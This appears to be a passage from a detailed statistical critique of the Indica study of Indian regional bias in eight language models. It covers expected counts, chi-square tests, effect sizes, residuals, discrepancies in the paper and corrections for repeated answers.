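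When Axios reported on *The silicon gaze* in February 2026, in *Study finds ChatGPT reflects stereotypes of U.S. cities and countries*, a ChatGPT spokesperson replied that research using forced-choice prompts and older models doesn't reflect typical use or the behaviour of current models. OpenAI had already written in *Introducing IndQA* that tests based on translation or multiple choice don't adequately capture context and culture.

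The complaint about old models was fair in the case of *The silicon gaze*, which used GPT-4o-mini. It had less force against Indica, which included GPT-5.2 and appeared within weeks of that model's release, though successors such as DeepSeek-V4 have since come out. The complaint about typical use is also reasonable, since few people give a chatbot four options and ask it to reply with a letter. There is some evidence that the format affects the results. Willison, in *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias* (2023), reports that Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor examined a claim that ChatGPT had a liberal bias that year and found that models were far more likely to answer open-ended questions without bias than multiple-choice ones.

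But the same two researchers pointed out in AI Snake Oil's *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias* (2023) that outsiders can't see what people ask chatbots, and so can't write prompts that represent typical use. OpenAI can see this, so if forced-choice results are misleading about ordinary conversations, the company is much better placed than its critics to show it.

Researchers force a choice partly because open-ended replies are expensive to collect by the million and hard to score. When Kerche and colleagues asked ChatGPT for the best country in the world, for example, it gave a long reply with several criteria and a list of countries. The researchers admit that forcing a choice suppresses ambiguity and nuance, and perhaps also the effects of the developers' work against bias. They accept this because they want to expose associations that a diplomatic answer would hide.

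A fixed list of options also gives a chi-square test the expected count it needs for each region. Free text provides no such count, because nobody can say how often a model with no regional preference would mention bangles, for example.

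## Counting selections and setting the expected counts

Each run is worth one point, which regions split equally if they share the chosen option, as the East and West do with "clothes". Madhusudan and colleagues write the observed count for a region *r* as

O(r) = Σ 1/|R|

Here R is the set of regions whose practice the chosen option describes, and |R| is the number of regions in it. The sum covers only the runs in which *r* belongs to R.

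The expected count, for a model that chooses among the options by lottery, is

E(r) = Σ (1/n) × (1/|Rᵢ|)

In this formula, *n* is the number of options in the question, and Rᵢ is the set of regions that option *i* represents. The first factor is the chance of picking the option, and the second is the region's share of the credit if the model picks it. For each run, the sum includes the option that describes the region's practice. If the answer key has no entry for the region, the region has no option in that run, and the run adds nothing to either of the region's counts.

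### Two runs, worked through

The paper's appendix illustrates the formulas with two runs. The first has one option for the North, one for the South, one shared by the East and West, and none for Central India. The model picks the Northern option. The second run has five options, one for each region, and the model picks the Eastern one.

| Region | Observed, run 1 | Observed, run 2 | Observed count | Expected, run 1 | Expected, run 2 | Expected count |
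|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 1 | 0 | 1.0 | 1/3 | 1/5 | 0.533 |
| South | 0 | 0 | 0.0 | 1/3 | 1/5 | 0.533 |
| East | 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 1/6 | 1/5 | 0.367 |
| West | 0 | 0 | 0.0 | 1/6 | 1/5 | 0.367 |
| Central | 0 | 0 | 0.0 | 0 | 1/5 | 0.200 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | 2.0 | 1 | 1 | 2.000 |

The observed and expected counts each add up to 2, the number of runs. The North and the East have the same observed count, but the East's selection ratio is higher (2.7 against 1.9) because its expected count under a lottery is lower. Two runs are too few to draw any conclusions from these ratios.

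Splitting the credit violates the chi-square test's assumption that every answer falls into exactly one category. A lottery over the four gift options would give the East half a point a quarter of the time, but the test treats this as a full point an eighth of the time. Both average an eighth of a point per run, but the variance is 3/64 with half points and 7/64 with full points. The East's count would therefore vary less by chance than the test assumes, which makes the test slightly too conservative.

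### Why 20 per cent is only approximate

Madhusudan and colleagues say that unbiased selection would choose each region about 20 per cent of the time. This rate need not hold for any single question. In the first run above, for example, a lottery gives the North a third of the credit and Central India nothing. The 20 per cent figure is a rough average over 79 questions that differ in how many options they have, which regions share an option and which regions have no answer.

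The paper doesn't print the expected counts, but its table of results gives each model's observed counts and selection ratios, and dividing one by the other recovers them. Qwen3-VL, for example, has 619 points for the North and a ratio of 1.32, so the expected count is about 469. Because the published ratios have only two decimals, each such estimate can be off by a few points. Seven of the models answered practically every run, so their expected counts should be the same, and averaging over the seven removes most of the rounding error. (DeepSeek-V3.2 is left out because its counts add up to only 2,345 instead of 2,370.)

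| Region | Observed count, average of eight models | Expected count | Expected share | Average selection ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 566 | 468 | 19.7% | 1.21 |
| South | 438 | 497 | 21.0% | 0.88 |
| East | 367 | 450 | 19.0% | 0.82 |
| West | 356 | 487 | 20.5% | 0.73 |
| Central | 639 | 468 | 19.7% | 1.37 |

The expected counts add up to 2,370, as they should. The averages in the second column come from the eight models' rows. The paper's row of averages lists 561 for the North and 360 for the East, which don't match those rows, but its average ratios are correct.

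So 20 per cent is a good approximation for Indica as a whole. Using it for every region would change Central India's ratio from 1.37 to 1.35 and the East's from 0.82 to about 0.78, and the regions would stay in the same order. The approximation matters a little more for individual models. DeepSeek-V3.2 gave the East 18.9 per cent of its choices, which looks slightly low compared with 20 per cent but is almost exactly the share expected from random selection.

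The paper's main text also defines a region's selection rate as how often the model chose its answer "when available", which would exclude questions where the region has no answer. But the percentages in the table are shares of all runs. For example, Qwen3-VL's 619 points for the North are 26.1 per cent of 2,370. A region could therefore have a low percentage just because it has many blanks. The selection ratio is safer to compare because blanks also lower the expected count.

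### A lottery over options or over regions

Madhusudan and colleagues' null hypothesis is that the model both picks among the options at random and favours no region. But a model that favours no region can still pick some options more often than others.

A model that answers the gift question by picking one of the five regions at random and giving that region's answer has no regional preference. It will output "jewelry", "bangles" and "sweets" a fifth of the time each, and "clothes" two fifths of the time, because two regions share that answer. After the credit for "clothes" is split, each region averages a fifth of a point per run. But Indica's formula sets the expected value at a quarter of a point for the North, South and Central India and an eighth for the East and West. In the test, the model would therefore appear to over-select the East and West, with a ratio of 1.6, and under-select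 the other three, with a ratio of 0.8.

Indica uses a uniform-over-options baseline, in which every option of a question is equally likely to be chosen. The imaginary model follows a uniform-over-regions baseline, in which every region with an answer is equally likely to have its practice chosen. Judged by Indica's formula, such a model would have this selection ratio for a region on a single question:

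ratio = n × k / m

Here *n* is the number of options, *m* is the number of regions with an answer, and *k* is the number of regions that share this region's practice, counting the region itself. For the East on the gift question, the ratio is 4 × 2 / 5 = 1.6. The most extreme case in Indica's format is a question with three options where three of the five regions share one. Those three regions have a ratio of 1.8, and the other two have a ratio of 0.6. When every region with an answer has an option to itself, the ratio is 1 and the two baselines agree.

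Mor-Lan and colleagues count in a way that fits the second baseline. When a reply matches the answer of several countries, each of them gets full credit, so "911" in reply to a Spanish question about the emergency number counts for both Mexico and the United States. To compensate, a country's expected share rises with the number of countries that have the same answer. Applied to the gift question, the two methods reach opposite verdicts on the same behaviour:

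| How the model chooses | Indica's ratio: North, South, Central | Indica's ratio: East, West | Mor-Lan and colleagues' ratio: North, South, Central | Mor-Lan and colleagues' ratio: East, West |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An option at random | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| A region at random, then its practice | 0.8 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

After shuffling, a model that knows nothing about Indian customs and picks a letter would effectively choose an option at random, so Indica's baseline naturally describes a model with no preference among the answers. Splitting the credit also keeps the total equal to the number of runs. Full credit counts some answers several times, so its totals can't go straight into a chi-square test.

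A lottery over options has a weakness, because its expected credits depend on how the researchers sort the answers. Suppose the West had said "baby clothes" and the reviewers had treated this as a different practice from "clothes". The question would then have five options, and the North's expected credit would fall from a quarter of a point to a fifth. If the model still chose jewelry as often as before, the North's ratio would rise by a quarter. With a lottery over regions, the North's expected credit is a fifth in either case. Indica's strict matching rule makes such a split plausible.

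Nobody can work out the second set of expected counts from the published totals, because they don't show which regions had answers and which shared them on each of the 79 questions. The answer key is public, though, so anyone could calculate them and see how far the ratios move. (Whether either kind of equality is a fair standard for a country whose regions differ in population is a separate matter.)

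### Could a taste for shared answers explain the result?

A model with no notion of regions could match the uniform-over-regions baseline by preferring answers that more of India shares. Under the formula above, regions with shared practices would then appear over-selected. If Central and North India share their practices more often than other regions do, models could seem to favour those two regions when they only favour widespread customs.

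The agreement rates between regions are evidence against this explanation, because the West also shares many of its answers with other regions but has the lowest selection ratio.

Sharing a practice lowers a region's expected count, so the recovered expected counts allow a second check. Central India and the West have almost the same number of answers in the full dataset (348 and 354). If that also holds for the 79 questions, Central India's lower expected count (468 against 487) suggests that it shares practices somewhat more often. On a question with four options, sharing with one other region cuts a region's expected credit over 30 runs from 7.5 points to 3.75, so the 19-point difference amounts to about five such questions.

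Now suppose that the models picked the shared option every time. On each of those five questions, Central India would get 15 points, 11.25 more than expected, and the West would get none, 7.5 fewer than expected. Over the five questions, this would create a gap of about 94 points between them. The real gap is about 302, since Central India is on average 171 points above its expected count and the West 131 below. On these assumptions, even always picking the shared option would explain less than a third of the real gap. The estimate is rough, and it would fail if Central India had answers on many more of the 79 questions than the West, because Central India could then share its practice more often without having a much lower expected count.

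A looser version of the explanation is harder to dismiss. Models may favour answers that are typical in some broader sense, whether or not several Indian regions share them. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) found that this preference can be very strong. Parikh asked 105 models to name one example from each of 95 categories, such as trees and tools, and also to pick any word, with eight attempts at each prompt. For trees, 95 per cent of the answers were "oak". On 28 of the 96 prompts, one answer made up at least 80 per cent of the total. Parikh could compare 20 of the categories with records of what people say, and the models' answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of them.

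If jewelry is a typical gift in the way that oak is a typical tree, then models will pick it for reasons unrelated to North India. The West's low count is consistent with this explanation, because a region can agree with its neighbours on many questions and still seldom have the most typical answer. The explanation also makes the agreement among Indica's eight models weaker evidence of a shared picture of India. Models from more than twenty developers agree on "oak", so eight models could tend towards the same answers without representing India in the same way. However, Parikh's prompts asked for a word without offering options, and it's unclear how far the habit extends to choosing among four descriptions of a custom.

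The results for DeepSeek-V3.2, one of the eight models, are weak evidence that a preference for typical answers causes the tilt. It had the third most unusual answers of the 105 models in Parikh's ranking, and in Indica it has the lowest ratio for Central India (1.25) and ties with Gemini 3 Flash for the lowest for the North (1.14). A model with a weaker preference for typical answers should show a weaker tilt if that preference is the cause. But when Parikh had the models give their most probable answer each time, most of the unusual models' answers became more like the others', so they had differed largely because those models sampled more widely. Wider sampling would weaken any preference, including a genuine preference for Central India.

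Two further counts could help to separate these explanations. The first would use only the questions, out of the 79, in which no regions share an option. The models can't favour a region there by choosing shared options, and the two baselines give the same expected counts. If Central and North India still lead, sharing isn't the main reason. The second count would give the models the same options in a question that doesn't mention India. If they choose jewelry just as often when the question is about new parents anywhere, that choice is weak evidence of which part of India they treat as the default.

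## The chi-square test and its results for eight models

Indica tests the null hypothesis that a model picks among the options at random, using the same chi-square statistic as in the die example. There are five regions instead of six faces, so the statistic has four degrees of freedom.

If a model did choose at random, the statistic would exceed 9.49 in 5 per cent of experiments and 18.47 in 0.1 per cent, according to the table *Critical values for χ²-distribution*. With four degrees of freedom, the p-value also has a short formula:

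p = (1 + χ²/2) × e^(−χ²/2)

Putting in 9.49 gives 0.05, as it should.

### Qwen3-VL, region by region

Qwen3-VL has the largest statistic of the eight models. The expected counts here are the ones recovered from the published ratios.

| Region | Observed | Expected | Difference | (Observed − expected)² / expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 619 | 468 | +151 | 48.7 |
| South | 394 | 497 | −103 | 21.3 |
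| East | 340 | 450 | −110 | 26.9 |
| West | 358 | 487 | −129 | 34.2 |
| Central | 659 | 468 | +191 | 78.0 |
| Total | 2,370 | 2,370 | 0 | 209.1 |

Madhusudan and colleagues report a chi-square statistic of 209.46. The small difference from the figure calculated here comes from rounding in the recovered expected counts. Either figure is about 22 times the threshold for significance at the 5 per cent level, and the formula gives a p-value of around 10⁻⁴⁴. Central and North India, two of the five regions, account for about 60 per cent of the total.

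### All eight models

The next table lists the selection ratios and chi-square value for each model, with the effect size w in the last column. The highest and lowest chi-square values are the published ones. The other six are recomputed from the published counts and could be off by a point or two.

| Model | North | South | East | West | Central | Chi-square | w |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
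| Qwen3-VL | 1.32 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 1.41 | 209.46 | 0.30 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.14 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.63 | 1.46 | 187 | 0.28 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.20 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.69 | 1.40 | 166 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.3 | 1.21 | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 1.39 | 160 | 0.26 |
| Grok-4 Fast | 1.26 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.86 | 1.33 | 144 | 0.25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.20 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 1.38 | 141 | 0.24 |
| Mistral Large | 1.23 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 1.31 | 114 | 0.22 |
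| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.14 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 1.25 | 80.70 | 0.19 |
| Average ratio | 1.21 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.73 | 1.37 | | |

Even the smallest chi-square statistic is more than eight times the threshold for significance at the 5 per cent level. Central India ranks first and the North second for all eight models. The West ranks last for seven models and the East for Grok-4 Fast. Gemini 3 Flash has the widest spread, with 683 points for Central India and 306 for the West.

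DeepSeek-V3.2's chi-square is low mainly because its preference for Central India is weaker than the other models'. Central India contributes 29 points to its statistic and between 44 and 99 to theirs. DeepSeek's even treatment of the East is a smaller reason. It picked Western practices 28 per cent less often than expected, though, and the West contributes nearly half of its statistic.

### How large the tilt is

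The p-values are a poor way to compare how biased these models are, because they also depend on how many answers the researchers collected. By the formula above, DeepSeek's p-value is about 10⁻¹⁶ and Qwen's about 10⁻⁴⁴, but the 10²⁸-fold difference doesn't measure how much more biased Qwen is. If Qwen had made its choices in the same proportions over 10 runs per question instead of 30, its chi-square would have been about 70, and with 300 runs it would have been over 2,000.

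The effect size w removes this dependence on the number of answers, N, by dividing the statistic by N before taking the square root. For Qwen, w is √(209.46 / 2,370) = 0.30. For DeepSeek, which had 2,345 credited answers, it is √(80.70 / 2,345) = 0.19.

A little algebra shows what these numbers mean:

w² = Σ (expected / N) × (selection ratio − 1)²

So w² is the average squared distance between a region's selection ratio and 1, weighted by each region's expected share, and w is a typical distance between a region's ratio and 1. Qwen's value of 0.30 means that it picked a typical region's practices about 30 per cent more or less often than a lottery would. For DeepSeek, the figure is about 19 per cent.

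The psychologist Jacob Cohen suggested calling a w of 0.1 small, 0.3 medium and 0.5 large, which puts most of these models a little below medium. Those labels are only a rough guide, and comparing the values with the extremes may be more helpful. A model that chose by lottery would still have a w of about 0.04 over 2,370 answers because of chance variation. A model that always chose Central India's practice would have a w of about 2, if Central India had its own answer to every question. The eight models are therefore clearly different from a lottery and very far from always choosing one region.

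If the answers were independent, the margin of error on each w would be about 0.04, and chance would not easily explain the difference between Qwen and DeepSeek. The order of the models in the middle of the table means little, because GPT-5.2, Llama, Grok and Claude are practically tied.

Two models can also have the same w while favouring different regions, because squaring removes the direction of each deviation. Grok and Claude have nearly equal w values, but Grok's largest shortfall is in the East and Claude's is in the West.

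### Which regions differ from chance

A large chi-square does not show which regions are responsible for it, and Sharpe (2015), in *Your Chi-Square Test is Statistically Significant*, found that researchers often do no further analysis to find out. Of the 121 chi-square tests in 13 psychology articles, 34 had more than one degree of freedom, and researchers followed up on almost none of those 34.

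Some authors pick out the most striking number, which can mislead. In one of Sharpe's examples, medical researchers comparing three models of care highlighted the 60.6 per cent of patients in one group who had commercial insurance. That group had only 33 patients, so its percentages could easily vary by chance. Five other combinations of group and insurance departed further from what would be expected by chance.

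Madhusudan and colleagues do better and calculate a residual for each region. Theirs is the Pearson residual:

(observed − expected) / √expected

A region's Pearson residual is its observed count minus its expected count, divided by the square root of the expected count. The residual's square is the region's contribution to the chi-square statistic. The residual is positive if the model picked the region's practice more often than expected under uniform selection, and negative if it picked it less often. For Qwen and Central India, the residual is 191 / √468 = 8.8.

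| Model | North | South | East | West | Central |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 7.0 | −4.6 | −5.2 | −5.8 | 8.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2.9 | −1.2 | −3.3 | −8.2 | 9.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.4 | −1.8 | −4.4 | −6.8 | 8.8 |
| Llama 3.3 | 4.5 | −2.0 | −4.4 | −6.7 | 8.5 |
| Grok-4 Fast | 5.6 | −3.3 | −6.4 | −3.1 | 7.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.3 | −2.5 | −4.3 | −5.6 | 8.1 |
| Mistral Large | 4.9 | −3.6 | −2.9 | −4.9 | 6.7 |
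| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 2.9 | −1.9 | −0.1 | −6.2 | 5.4 |

These are recomputed from the counts. They agree to within 0.1 with the residuals that the paper gives for the South and the West.

The paper treats a residual beyond ±1.96 as significant at the 5 per cent level. That threshold comes from the normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the Pearson residual varies slightly less than that. As Penn State's *Binomial and Multinomial Inference* explains, a count with probability π over n independent trials has a variance of nπ(1 − π). The expected count is nπ, so dividing by its square root leaves out the factor (1 − π). The adjusted residual puts it back:

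(observed − expected) / √(expected × (1 − expected share))

With an expected share of about a fifth, √(1 − 0.2) is 0.89, so each adjusted residual is about 12 per cent larger than the Pearson residual. Qwen's 8.8 for Central India becomes 9.9. Using ±1.96 with Pearson residuals gives a false alarm in about 3 per cent of cases instead of 5, so the paper's test of each region is a little too strict. (The names are confusing. Madhusudan and colleagues call their version the "standardized residual", as the statistics program SPSS does, but some textbooks use that name for the adjusted version.)

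The correction matters only for results near the 5 per cent significance threshold, and nearly all of those are in the South. GPT-5.2's residual there goes from −1.8 to −2.1 and becomes significant. With adjusted residuals, 38 of the 40 combinations of model and region are significant, all except Gemini on the South and DeepSeek on the East.

### Forty comparisons at once

With 40 residuals and a 5 per cent threshold, about two would be significant by chance even if all eight models chose regions uniformly at random. The Bonferroni correction, a common remedy, divides the 5 per cent by the number of comparisons. With 40 comparisons, this raises the cutoff for the size of a residual from 1.96 to about 3.23. Sharpe also quotes a simpler rule from the statistician Alan Agresti, which looks for adjusted residuals beyond about 2 when there are few cells and about 3 when there are many.

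Of the 40 adjusted residuals, 33 still pass the stricter threshold, including all 16 for Central and North India, though those for Gemini and DeepSeek in the North only just pass. In the South, only the residuals for Qwen, Mistral and Grok pass.

The number of comparisons matters here because Madhusudan and colleagues use the residuals to say which models significantly under-select a region. Sharpe allows for omitting the correction when the residuals only serve to show which regions deserve a closer look.

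The eight overall tests also need a correction for multiple comparisons, but all eight results remain significant after it. Dividing the 5 per cent significance level by eight raises the chi-square threshold from 9.49 to about 14.4, and the smallest statistic is 80.70.

García Pérez, Núñez Antón and Alcalá Quintana (2015), in *Analysis of residuals in contingency tables*, raise a more technical objection to testing residuals only after the overall test is significant. They point out that similar two-step routines substantially alter the rate of false alarms in other kinds of test. This probably makes little difference to Indica, because all eight models passed the first step by a wide margin and none were excluded.

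### Is Central India ahead of the North?

Central India has the highest count for every model, so it is the default region of all eight by the definition used here. But a residual compares a region's count with the count expected under uniform selection, so it doesn't show whether Central India's lead over the North is larger than chance would produce.

Because the two regions have almost the same expected count, one can compare their observed counts directly:

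z = (Central − North) / √(Central + North)

For Qwen this is (659 − 619) / √1,278 = 1.1. The other values are 4.4 for Gemini, 2.7 for GPT-5.2, 2.5 for Llama, 2.4 for Claude, 1.6 for DeepSeek, 1.1 for Mistral and 1.0 for Grok.

If this comparison had been planned in advance, the usual threshold of 1.96 could be used, and four models would exceed it. For a comparison suggested by the results, Sharpe describes a stricter threshold, the square root of the critical value for the overall test. Here that is √9.49, or about 3.08, and only Gemini exceeds it.

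So for Qwen, Grok, Mistral and DeepSeek, it is safer to say that Central and North India lead together. The formula is somewhat too cautious because it doesn't account for the way half points from an option the two regions share cancel out. Central India comes first in all eight models, which would be unlikely if each result were an independent coin toss, but the models answered the same 79 questions and probably learned from much of the same text.

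### Where the text and the tables disagree

The excess of 30 to 40 per cent reported in the abstract is too high for the North, where only Qwen reaches that range, at 32 per cent. The average excess for the North and Central India combined is also below the range, at 29 per cent. Madhusudan and colleagues kept the abstract's figure in the version published in July 2026, so the table is a better source for quoting the two regions' results.

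The residuals for the East are a second problem. The text gives a range from −1.9 for Mistral to −5.7 for Grok, but the published counts and ratios give −2.9 and −6.4:

- Mistral: (389 − 450) / √450 = −2.9
- Grok: (315 − 450) / √450 = −6.4

An expected count of about 430 would roughly produce both of the text's figures, but it doesn't fit the published data, where Grok's 315 points and ratio of 0.70 imply 450. The text may describe an earlier version of the calculation.

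The error changes the conclusion about Mistral. A residual of −1.9 falls just inside the paper's threshold, so Mistral would join DeepSeek in selecting the East about as often as expected under uniform selection. With the recomputed figure, Mistral clearly under-selects the East by the paper's standard, and DeepSeek is the only exception.

The third disagreement concerns the South. The paper names three models that significantly under-select it (Qwen, Mistral and Grok) and describes the other five as close to the expected frequency. But one of those five, Claude, has a published residual of −2.5, well past the stated threshold of 1.96. Llama and DeepSeek, both listed at −2.0, also seem to exceed the threshold, although rounding makes this uncertain.

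The three named models happen to be the ones that pass after a Bonferroni correction for 40 comparisons, so the paper's description of the South would be defensible with a stricter threshold than the one it states. With the stated threshold and adjusted residuals, seven of the eight models under-select the South, and the region's results look more like a milder form of the pattern in the East and West than a mixed case.

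None of these mistakes changes the main result, since the counts themselves show all eight models favouring Central and North India.

### The conditions of the test

The chi-square test assumes that the counts follow a multinomial distribution. According to Penn State, this requires a fixed number of independent trials, outcomes that are mutually exclusive and cover every possibility, and the same probabilities on every trial. The chi-square approximation also requires counts that aren't too small, usually at least 5, although some statisticians prefer 10.

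Indica's expected counts are easily large enough for the chi-square test. The smallest is about 445, for the East with DeepSeek. The number of trials is also fixed, apart from the few runs that produced no credited answer.

The outcomes aren't mutually exclusive, because regions that share an option split the point. This makes the test slightly too conservative, as the earlier comparison of half points and full points showed.

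The probabilities aren't the same on every trial either, because a region's chance under the lottery depends on the question. This also makes the real counts vary less than the test assumes. If a region's chance is 0.3 on half the questions and 0.1 on the other half, the average variance per run is (0.21 + 0.09) / 2 = 0.15, compared with 0.16 for a constant chance of 0.2. The effect is small, and it makes a false alarm less likely.

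A simulation would avoid both problems. A researcher could take the 79 questions with their actual options, have a computer pick an option at random 30 times for each question, and add up the credit exactly as Indica does. Repeating this several thousand times would show how large the chi-square statistic becomes when selection is random. The resulting threshold would replace the theoretical 9.49 and would probably be somewhat lower.

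The remaining condition, independence, is much more doubtful, because a model tends to give similar answers each time it sees the same question.

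## Repeated answers to the same question and what significance then means

A model that treats jewelry as the usual gift for new parents may choose it in all 30 runs of the gift question. Indica's test then counts 30 choices for the North, although they reflect a single association. Each model's 2,370 answers come from 79 questions, so the published chi-square statistics may rest on much less evidence than they appear to.

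### Two null hypotheses

Madhusudan and colleagues test the hypothesis that a model picks among the options at random in every run. Most readers will care more about the hypothesis that the model has no regional bias. A model without regional bias can still have strong preferences on individual questions, as long as those preferences don't favour any region's practices across many questions.

A model can give the same answer every time it is asked a question and still have no regional tilt. For example, it might pick the Northern practice in all 30 runs about gifts and the Eastern one in all 30 runs about discounts, with its preferred region varying at random from question to question. This model isn't choosing at random on each run, because random choice among four options would almost never give the same answer 30 times. Any model that answers consistently violates the hypothesis of random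 choice in this way, so rejecting that hypothesis doesn't establish a tilt.

The chi-square test would nearly always give a significant result for this model. Suppose every question has five options, one for each region. Each region should then be the favourite on about 16 of the 79 questions. Central India would be the favourite on 20 or more by chance about one time in seven. But each question counts 30 times, so if Central India is the favourite on 20, the test compares 600 points with an expected 474. That difference alone adds 33.5 to the statistic, well above the significance threshold of 9.49 for all five regions together.

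Answering every question 30 times in the same way multiplies all the observed and expected counts by 30. The squared differences grow by a factor of 900, so the statistic is 30 times as large as with one answer per question. With one answer per question and no tilt, the statistic averages 4, its number of degrees of freedom. The imaginary model therefore averages 30 × 4 = 120 and exceeds 9.49 about 99 per cent of the time. Indica's published statistics run from 80.70 to 209.46, so 120 is well inside their range. Only 5 per cent of models of this kind would exceed about 285, and none of the eight reaches that.

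The models did favour Central and North India on these 79 questions, whatever the reason, and that is enough for someone who only wants to describe those questions. But a claim about which region models treat as typical of India also applies to customs the questions didn't cover. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, therefore treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger set of possible questions. The choice of questions is then also a source of chance variation, and repeating the same questions doesn't reduce it.

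### The design effect

The within-question correlation, ρ, measures how consistently a model repeats its answers. It is the correlation between the credit a region receives in two runs of the same question. A ρ of 0 means that the runs are independent, a ρ of 1 means that the model always repeats itself, and real models fall somewhere in between.

Let v be the variance of Central India's credit from a single run. The variance of a sum is the sum of the separate variances plus the covariance of every ordered pair. Thirty runs of a question have 30 variances of v and 30 × 29 ordered pairs, each with a covariance of ρv:

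variance over 30 runs = 30v + 30 × 29 × ρv = 30v × [1 + (30 − 1)ρ]

Independent runs would have a variance of 30v. The factor in square brackets is the design effect, which is 1 when ρ is 0 and 30 when ρ is 1. The idea comes from survey research, where people in the same household or village tend to give similar answers. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces it to Kish's 1965 work and applies it to language models. Margins of error grow with the square root of the design effect, so a design effect of 4 doubles them.

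The chi-square statistic adds up squared deviations, so it grows in proportion to the design effect. For a model with no tilt, the statistic averages 4 times the design effect, and dividing it by the design effect brings it back to the usual scale. This correction assumes that ρ is the same for every region and that answers to different questions are independent.

With ρ = 1, Qwen's chi-square statistic falls from 209.46 to 6.98, which is below the critical value of 9.49 and has a p-value of about 0.14. Qwen's result stays significant only if the design effect is below 209.46 / 9.49, or about 22, which means a ρ below about 0.73. DeepSeek's result stays significant only if ρ is below about 0.26.

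| Model | Chi-square if ρ = 1 | Significant only if ρ is below | Favourite option's share of runs at that ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 6.98 | 0.73 | 89% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6.21 | 0.64 | 85% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.50 | 0.57 | 81% |
| Llama 3.3 | 5.35 | 0.55 | 81% |
| Grok-4 Fast | 4.78 | 0.49 | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.70 | 0.48 | 77% |
| Mistral Large | 3.81 | 0.38 | 71% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 2.69 | 0.26 | 63% |

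Madhusudan and colleagues do not report a value of ρ or correct for repeated answers. The figures in the table were calculated from their published statistics, not taken from their paper.

The last column translates each limit into behaviour for a simple case. There are four options from four different regions, and the model picks its favourite with probability p and splits the remaining runs equally among the others. If it has no regional tilt, then

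ρ = ((4p − 1) / 3)²

DeepSeek's result would therefore stop being significant if the model typically picked the same option in 19 or more of the 30 runs. For Qwen, the threshold would be about 27.

### How consistent the models probably are

Measurements from other tasks suggest that ρ could easily be high enough to affect significance. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), models judged each item ten times. Across 21 combinations of model and prompt on one dataset, ρ was between 0.50 and 0.93, which made ten judgements equivalent to between one and two independent ones. The correlation had no apparent relation to model size. According to the table above, the results for four of Indica's eight models would stay significant at a ρ of 0.50, and none would at 0.93.

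The models tested in Indica may be less consistent than this. Its questions have no right answer for India as a whole, so a model may alternate between two customs, and shuffling the options also adds some variation. However, when Kerche and colleagues repeated identical queries about named places, GPT-4o-mini gave the same answer 97 per cent of the time.

*Who Gets Named* (Żatuchin, 2026) reports a lower figure. It measured how often four chatbots named an individual professional, such as an estate agent, when a customer asked for one. Each of the 120 prompts received 20 answers, five from each chatbot. The correlation within prompts was 0.258 and the design effect was 5.90, so the 2,400 answers were equivalent to about 407 independent ones. Because this correlation pools four chatbots that differed a good deal, a single chatbot's answers to one prompt were probably more alike than it indicates.

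Madhusudan and colleagues say that their complete dataset and code are public. If the release includes each model's 30 answers to every question, anyone can calculate ρ for Indica instead of guessing it. If it has only the questions and the answer key, a researcher could run the 79 questions again on the models that are still available, which would require 2,370 one-letter answers per model.

### Shared credit has the opposite effect

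Half points from shared options make the test more conservative, which partly offsets the effect of repeated answers. For a model that picks at random, the average statistic is

Σ (variance of a region's credit / its expected credit)

When five regions each have their own option, a region's credit per run has an expected value of 0.2 and a variance of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. The ratio of variance to expected value is 0.8, and the five regions' ratios add up to 4, as assumed in the theory.

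In the three-option example from Indica's appendix, the East and West share an option and Central India has none. The North and South each have a variance of 2/9 and an expected credit of 1/3, so the ratio of variance to expected credit is 2/3 for each. The East and West each get half a point a third of the time, which gives a variance of 1/18, an expected credit of 1/6 and a ratio of 1/3. The four ratios add up to 2, half of the 4 that the theory assumes.

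Indica mixes several formats, and over the whole set each region's expected share of the credit is about a fifth. The average statistic for random picking must therefore be between about 2.2 and 4, depending on how often regions share an option. So the limits in the table are the lowest possible. If the true average is 3, Qwen's result stays significant up to a ρ of 0.98 and DeepSeek's up to 0.36. If the average is below about 2.9, Qwen's result stays significant even at ρ = 1. The results for Grok, Claude, Mistral and DeepSeek would not be significant at ρ = 1 for any average in that range.

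### Tests that allow for repeated answers

A better test can start from a table with a row for each of the 79 questions and a column for each of the five regions. Each entry is the credit a region received over the 30 runs of a question, minus the credit expected from random choice. For a single region, the simplest analysis is a t-test of whether the 79 differences in its column average zero. This follows Miller's advice to take one average per question and calculate the margin of error from those averages. Miller warns against pooling all the repeated answers as if they were independent.

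The Rao–Scott correction does the same job for all five regions at once:

1. Calculate the variance of the 79 differences for each region and multiply it by 79. The result estimates how much the region's total would vary with a different draw of questions.
2. Divide it by the region's expected count.
3. Add up the five results and divide by 4, the degrees of freedom. This gives an average design effect.
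4. Divide the original chi-square statistic by the average design effect and compare the result with 9.49.

This procedure doesn't require a separate estimate of ρ, and it also corrects for shared credit, because it calculates the variances from the credits that the regions actually received. J. N. K. Rao and A. J. Scott introduced the correction in *The Analysis of Categorical Data From Complex Sample Surveys* (1981) and extended it to tables with more dimensions in *On Chi-Squared Tests for Multiway Contingency Tables* (1984). Standard software includes the correction. SAS's *Rao-Scott Chi-Square Test* explains that users can supply their own expected proportions instead of equal ones, which Indica would need.

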